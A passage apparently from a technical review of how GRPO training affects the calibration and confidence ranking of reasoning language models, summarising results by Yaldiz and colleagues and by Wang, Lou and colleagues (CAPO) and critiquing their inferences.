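| OpenAI moderation | 79.4%, 86.5%, 88.5% | 0.193, 0.042, 0.113 |
| XSTest | 79.8%, 83.0%, 84.6% | 0.189, 0.090, 0.153 |

GRPO lowered ECE on all four sets, so it did not create the overconfidence, which was already present after the models' earlier training. Averaged over the table, GRPO raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose from about 0.98 to 0.99. The improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy, as it had when *Know When You're Wrong* applied GRPO to a similar model.

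The SFT models were much better calibrated than the GRPO models, including on the new questions. But the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT models answered immediately, so some of the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

To investigate this, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. They conclude that the reasoning already determines the final letter, so GRPO has no calibrated responses to reinforce. If 45 of the 64 responses end in B and 19 in C, each with a letter probability of 0.999, the model's uncertainty is in the split between responses, and applying a temperature to one final letter can't recover it. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding on the long-answer benchmark that, of four confidence measures, only the share of ten sampled responses that agreed was well calibrated.

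Yaldiz and colleagues found that the starting Qwen3 models gave most answers a confidence near 1, whereas the probabilities from the larger Qwen3 reasoning model in the replication were spread out. This difference complicates the division by provider. Both results can be right because the models and tasks differ, but it would be too broad to conclude that Qwen3 reasoning models are calibrated.

Their proposed fix changes the reinforcement learning objective to act directly on the probability of the final letter. It lowered ECE by up to 0.09 while keeping accuracy about the same as with ordinary GRPO.

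Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measured ranking instead of ECE. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and sampled several responses to each mathematics problem. They used the average log probability per token as a response's confidence, and measured how often a right response had higher confidence than a wrong response to the same problem. This rate fell steadily during training as accuracy rose.

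Their explanation starts from the gap t between the confidence of a right response and that of a wrong one. They show that the GRPO gradient is the same as the gradient for minimizing −t, averaged over pairs. That objective rewards widening an already large gap as much as correcting a pair in the wrong order. For example, two pairs with gaps of 0.1 and 5 are both in the right order. Changing the gaps to −0.5 and 7 improves the objective, because their sum rises from 5.1 to 6.5, but it puts the first pair in the wrong order. The same change makes the logistic loss log(1 + e^{−t}) worse, raising its total from 0.651 to 0.975. Wang and colleagues build their method, CAPO, on this loss and report calibration gains of up to 15% for the 1.5B model, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's.

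The proof shows only that GRPO doesn't guarantee a good ranking, although the abstract comes close to claiming that the ranking must get worse. The measured fall could also occur without the model losing any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because each measurement uses responses from the model at that point in training. If GRPO first removes the mistakes that were easiest to recognize, the remaining ones will be harder to tell from right answers. Scoring one fixed set of responses with the model before and after training would distinguish a loss of ability from a harder set of responses.
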